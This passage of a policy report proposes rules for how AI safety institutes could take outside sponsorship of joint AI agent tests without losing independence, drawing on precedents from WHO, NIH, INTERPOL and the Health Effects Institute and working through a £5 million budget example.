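| FIFA and INTERPOL | Possible subject of investigations | INTERPOL | INTERPOL | Sum in 2011; one clause in 2015 | INTERPOL ended it and returned €2.9m |
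| WHO Foundation | Varies; partly unknown | Separate foundation | Foundation and donors | Largest unnamed donor about three years late | Still running; dispute over anonymity |
| Alcohol trial | Sales of alcohol | NIH's foundation | NIH staff and researchers, after talks with companies | Companies on the foundation's website; the talks in the press in 2018 | NIH stopped it |
| Football league's gift | Reputation of the sport | NIH's foundation | NIH | Sum in 2012; dispute in the press in 2015 | Lapsed with about $16m unspent |
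| Health Effects Institute (HEI) | Rules on vehicle emissions | HEI | HEI's research committee | Sponsors and all results, routinely | Running since 1980 |
| UN AI panel | No AI company among the named donors | UN | The panel | Donors' names in 2026, without sums | Dispute since September 2026 |

Each case is in the table because it illustrates something about money and independence, so the cases are not a representative sample. Scandals are over-represented because reporters and investigators leave documents behind. Arrangements that work well attract little attention, as do those in which a donor quietly gets its way. The table therefore cannot show how often sponsorship goes wrong or prove that any one rule determined how a case turned out. Much of what outsiders know about HEI, the longest-running success, comes from HEI itself.

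Having a separate body receive the money does not seem to be enough. HEI is such a body, but both of the failed NIH projects also had one. The difference is that government and industry agreed on HEI's board before any research began, whereas NIH's foundation joined the alcohol trial after the important conversations were over. A donor can also pick the project without compromising it. NTI picked the fuel bank, but governments could vote it down and had to pay two thirds of the cost.

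The cases that ended badly all involved late discovery, although the public knew about some of the funders early on. According to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, the New York Times reported in July 2017, seven months before the first patient enrolled, that the alcohol industry would pay for the trial. The trial went ahead, but it collapsed when the newspaper reported how officials had won the money. A disclosure rule that covers only names and sums would not have revealed how they did so.

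The size of the contribution also matters, and it should be measured against the cost of the project. INTERPOL's later cap, based on its total income, would not have stopped Philip Morris's gift. In the alcohol trial, private donors were to pay 77% of the money NIH accounted for. In the two cases that worked best, the fuel bank and HEI, governments provided at least half of the funding for most of the time.

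### Four policies on who may pay

The simplest policy is to let only governments pay. The institutes would then need no interest test or share cap, and could tell readers that nobody who sells AI had paid for the work. The sums are manageable, since a £5 million test split equally among the ten members would cost each £500,000.

But governments also have an interest in how the institutes judge their national companies' models. Most of the leading developers are American, and the American side has said openly that it wants the Network's practices to reflect American values. A French official would probably also be reluctant to publish a poor result for Mistral. A test that only governments pay for can therefore still be biased, and readers may be less alert to the bias because no sponsor is named. The members could reduce the risk by never letting an institute lead tests of models from its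 own country. None of the cases offers a precedent for such a rule, and the American institute would probably object to it most.

A more generous policy would admit foundations but keep companies out. Foundations have no model to sell, and they can pay for things that ministries find hard to justify, such as a Kenyan team's work on a test that a British institute leads. Coefficient's support for Redwood Research shows that they can also build up organisations no government had thought of funding. However, Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support for AI assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and much of the new money will come from people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. The policy is hard to defend because it would let a foundation funded by a developer's shares sponsor a test of that developer, but would bar a translation company with no stake in AI from doing so.

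The members could instead accept sponsorship from companies that have no direct interest in the result. This deals with the conflict of interest itself, and some companies have good reasons to want accurate tests. A bank that plans to let AI agents handle payments, for example, would want to know which ones leak customers' details, whichever developer made them.

Deciding what counts as a direct interest is difficult. WHO (2019) reported that its staff had struggled to decide how broadly to interpret its ban on organisations that further the tobacco industry's interests. WHO also wanted to cosponsor large health events, but often found that the other sponsors included companies with a possible stake in the outcome. The problem is worse in AI, because the bank may have negotiated a discount with one developer and a cloud company may own part of another.

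A pooled fund open to any funder avoids most of these judgements. No company pays for a particular test, so none can reward a lenient tester. HEI has been funded through a version of this arrangement for 45 years. A pooled fund would also let developers contribute, and they have the most money and arguably ought to bear some of the cost.

However, pooling does not counter an interest that all the payers share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also discusses FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American securities firms. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but critics worry that the public representatives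 develop conflicts of interest over time.

A fund also cannot pool every kind of support. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the laboratories it works with, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A fund cannot pool early access and hand it out anonymously, because the evaluator will always know which company provided it.

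For a first project, the members should judge funders by their stake in the result rather than their legal form, and keep governments as the main funders. This would exclude a foundation with a large holding in the developer under test, but might allow the bank. A pooled fund would make more sense later, once there are enough projects to justify a neutral body to run it.

### The register entry

The rules below are a proposal that no institution has adopted as a set, and their deadlines, percentages and exact wording are new. The rules begin with a public register that has a seven-field entry for each contribution.

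| Field | Contents | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate source | The person or company whose money it is, however many foundations it passed through | The WHO Foundation's unnamed donors |
| Amount | Money received, with the date; promises listed separately | The synthetic content pledges |
| In-kind value | Quantity, market price and method of valuation | The missing values for computing power in the Alignment Project |
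| Conditions | Everything the funder asked for, including deadlines and matching funds | NTI's public offer |
| Holdings | Stakes of the funder and its main donors in AI developers | Foundations with AI wealth; this field is new |
| Contacts before signing | Date, participants and subjects of each discussion | The alcohol trial |
| Agreement text | The full contract, with any deletions marked | The contract between Philip Morris and INTERPOL, which nobody outside can check |

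The field for in-kind value is the easiest to neglect. Under the World Health Assembly's framework, WHO's finance department helps set a value for donated medicines and similar products, and WHO then records that value in its audited accounts and its register. An institute could do the same for computing credits. Access to an unreleased model has no price, so the institute could instead record how long the access lasted and how many testers had it.

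The contacts field will probably cause the most complaints, because people dislike recording informal conversations. But such conversations can determine who gets the work. *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* (Begley and Joseph, 2018) quotes the NIH working group's finding that early discussions gave the alcohol trial's eventual leader "a competitive advantage not available to other applicants".

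### The model rules

1. The receiving body enters every outside contribution in the register and names the sponsors in the test report itself. WHO keeps a register of this kind. The second requirement is new, since the American, British and EU gift rules do not include it.

2. The receiving body publishes the entry, the agreement and the test plan at least 30 days before work starts. If the testers later change the plan, they publish the change with a date and a reason. NTI's offer and the alcohol trial support early publication, from opposite sides.

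3. Nobody may pay for a test in which they have a direct interest. This covers a developer whose model the institutes test, compare or use as a grader, and any funder with a substantial stake in such a developer. Companies may not pay for work on methods that the Network intends to recommend. An institute may still ask developers for access to their models if it controls the work and the publication. These rules follow WHO's, but the parts on graders and shareholders are new.

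4. Everyone who chooses models, writes tasks, grades answers or edits the report declares paid work and shareholdings from the past three years. People with an interest in a tested developer or a sponsor withdraw from the decisions it affects, and the report lists the withdrawals. The Alignment Project supports this rule by omission, because it announced a grant to an adviser's organisation without mentioning a recusal.

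5. No outside funder supplies more than 25% of a project's cost, and governments supply at least half. In-kind support counts at its market price, and a developer counts as one funder with any foundation that depends on its shares. HEI's core budget is the model for the government half. INTERPOL limits each donor to 15% of its income, but the 25% figure and the comparison with project costs are new.

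6. The institute publishes the results whatever they are. The sponsor gets ten working days to point out factual errors, and cannot delay publication or advertise its contribution. HEI publishes negative results as a matter of course, and WHO bars company donors from using their gifts in promotional material.

7. The sponsor pays in full before the institute names the testers, and cannot ask for the money back. The institute can end the agreement if the sponsor breaks it or comes under serious investigation, and then returns what it has not spent. The football league's gift supports the first half of this rule, and INTERPOL's contract with FIFA the second.

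8. An outside auditor checks the register, the declarations and the contact logs once a year, and can read everything the institute withholds from the public. The members that did not receive the money appoint the auditor. The 1986 review of HEI by the GAO, which also covered internal controls, is a precedent. The method of appointment is new.

The 30-day rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a newly released model was found to help people attack hospitals, the institutes should not have to wait a month before testing it. WHO's director-general may apply its procedures flexibly in a health emergency, but must inform the member states promptly and justify the decision in the annual report. The Network could adopt a similar exception and have the auditor check afterwards that the emergency was real.

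Freezing the test plan would also be a mistake. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network's members tested AI agents together, using language models to grade the agents' work. The first grading instructions listed only ways to fail, so some agents that had behaved well were marked as failures. The testers then rewrote the instructions to define success too. A rule against changes would have forced them to keep the bad version. But a sponsor could ask for such a change for selfish reasons, so readers need to know when it was made and why.

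The audit is worth paying for because people rarely enter in a register what they want to hide. According to Scientific American, several NIAAA employees discussed in 2014 whether to keep quiet about a new paper showing that moderate drinking was harmful, unless NIH administrators specifically asked. An auditor would be responsible for asking about such things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists credible oversight of auditors among the conditions for audits of AI developers to work, and institutes that take sponsors' money need that oversight at least as much as private auditing firms do.

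### A joint test of AI agents for £5 million

The project that Seah and colleagues describe is a good test case for the rules. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The members published their results at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and the full report followed in 2026. The full report credits about 70 people by name, so even the declarations under rule 4 would take a fair amount of work.

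Suppose the members plan a larger version. Governments offer £3.0 million. A developer whose model is being tested offers £1.0 million in cash and computing credits worth £0.5 million at list price. A foundation that owns shares in AI companies offers £0.5 million.

| Funder | Contribution | Share with credits counted | Share without credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | £3.0m | 60% | 67% |
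| Developer | £1.0m and £0.5m in credits | 30% | 22% |
| Foundation | £0.5m | 10% | 11% |
| Total | | £5.0m | £4.5m |

Under a 25% cap, the developer's offer is acceptable if the credits don't count and too large if they count at list price. The offer reaches the cap when the credits are valued at about £167,000, a third of the list price. If they cost the developer less than that to provide, it could argue that it had stayed within the limit. Rule 5 settles this by using the market price, which is also what the institutes save by not buying the computing power themselves.

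Governments could manipulate the figures too. If they added £1.0 million of their own staff time to the budget, the total would rise to £6.0 million and the developer's £1.5 million would be exactly 25% of it, although nobody had contributed anything new. The members should therefore fix the budget, and whether it includes staff time, before they invite offers.

The developer's offer is unacceptable regardless of these calculations, because the institutes would be testing its own model. The direct-interest test rules out its cash at 30%, 22% or 2%. The offer also fails the ban on company money for methods. Seah and colleagues write that the real test was meant to help the Network build common practices for testing agents, and that results and model capabilities were not its main focus. The ban would therefore also exclude a company with no model in the test.

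The details of the real test suggest that this is warranted even when a test doesn't rank products. The cybersecurity work compared two models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking exercises. In one comparison, model E led by 11 percentage points on the easier set, 67.5% against 56.5%, but by only about two points on the harder one. Model E also did worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, while model F was hardly affected. In the work on fraud, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task outright, which penalises overcautious models. A developer could give respectable arguments for the choices that favour its own model, and the testers might never notice the bias.

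Whether the institutes can accept the foundation's offer depends on which shares it owns. If much of the foundation's wealth is in shares of the developer under test, the institutes should refuse the money under rule 3. The cap would also rule it out, because the foundation and the developer would count as one funder with 40% of the budget, or 33% without the credits. If the shares are in a chip maker, the interest is indirect, and the institutes could accept the money and list the holding in the register. Shares in a rival developer that is not in the test are harder to classify. The rival might gain from a bad result, but only if customers read the report and switch. The institutes would probably have to decide by the size of the holding, and explain their decision.

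If the foundation passes the rules, the project has £3.5 million, 14% of it from the foundation. That leaves a gap of £1.5 million. Refusing the developer's offer therefore means shrinking the test or finding more public money. To close the gap, governments would need to add £150,000 per member.

Some of the gap may close by itself, because the real test suggests that the members bought more computing than they needed. Seah and colleagues ran each hacking exercise ten times, but the uncertainty in the results barely fell after about five runs. Stopping at five would roughly halve the bill for that part of the work. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly improved its success rate. However, the two models solved only about one in ten of the harder exercises, and stronger models may make better use of a large budget.

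The institutes would still need the developer's model. If it is on sale, the cleanest solution is to buy access at the published price, like any other customer. If it is unreleased, they can ask for free access under the exception in rule 3, approach other developers as well, and record the access in the register. For work that is purely about methods, they could avoid this problem by using models that anyone can download, as the real cybersecurity tests did.

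### How secrecy limits disclosure

The report on the real test calls the models A to F and describes them only in general terms, such as "larger, closed-weights" (outsiders cannot download the model). This was reasonable for a test of methods, since newspapers would otherwise have written about who won. With a sponsor, however, readers could see from the register that a developer or its shareholder had paid, but not whether that developer's model was the one that led by 11 points. They also could not check for national favouritism, because the labels hide which country each model comes from.

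The members could name the models whenever an outside funder has any stake in a developer. If they have a good reason not to, the auditor should hold the key that identifies the models and confirm in the report that no sponsor had a direct interest in any of them, including those that graded the others. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, which is worse than seeing the names but much better than having to trust the institute.

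Security is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a test of an advanced model could produce it. If an agent finds a new way into a power company's systems, the institutes cannot publish the transcript. Even the register entry might reveal that a developer has an unreleased model and roughly when it will be released.

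Most facts about the money can still be public. An attacker learns nothing useful from the sponsor's name, the amount or the exit clause, so the institutes should rarely have to delete them. If the entry would reveal an unreleased model, they could delay it until the release, or for six months at most, provided the auditor agrees. For the rest, a practical model is WHO's register, which has separate levels of access for the public, the member states, WHO's staff and a small number of people who may see confidential information. The Network would need to be careful about what it shares with all its members, because some have weaker cybersecurity.

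A sponsor that dislikes a result could also use secrecy as an excuse, claiming that publication would be dangerous, and the claim might be true. The institutes should therefore decide what to withhold, and they should state in the report that they have withheld material and what kind it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels to make clear what an audit can and cannot conclude. With a similar label on a partly secret test, readers would know how much of the evidence the auditor had seen.

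All of this helps less as more of the testing is kept secret. If outsiders cannot rerun a test, they have to trust the institute's independence, so only public money should fund such tests. In the example project, governments would pay for all the cybersecurity work, and the foundation's £0.5 million would go towards the tests on fraud and data leaks, where the institutes can publish most of the tasks and the translations.
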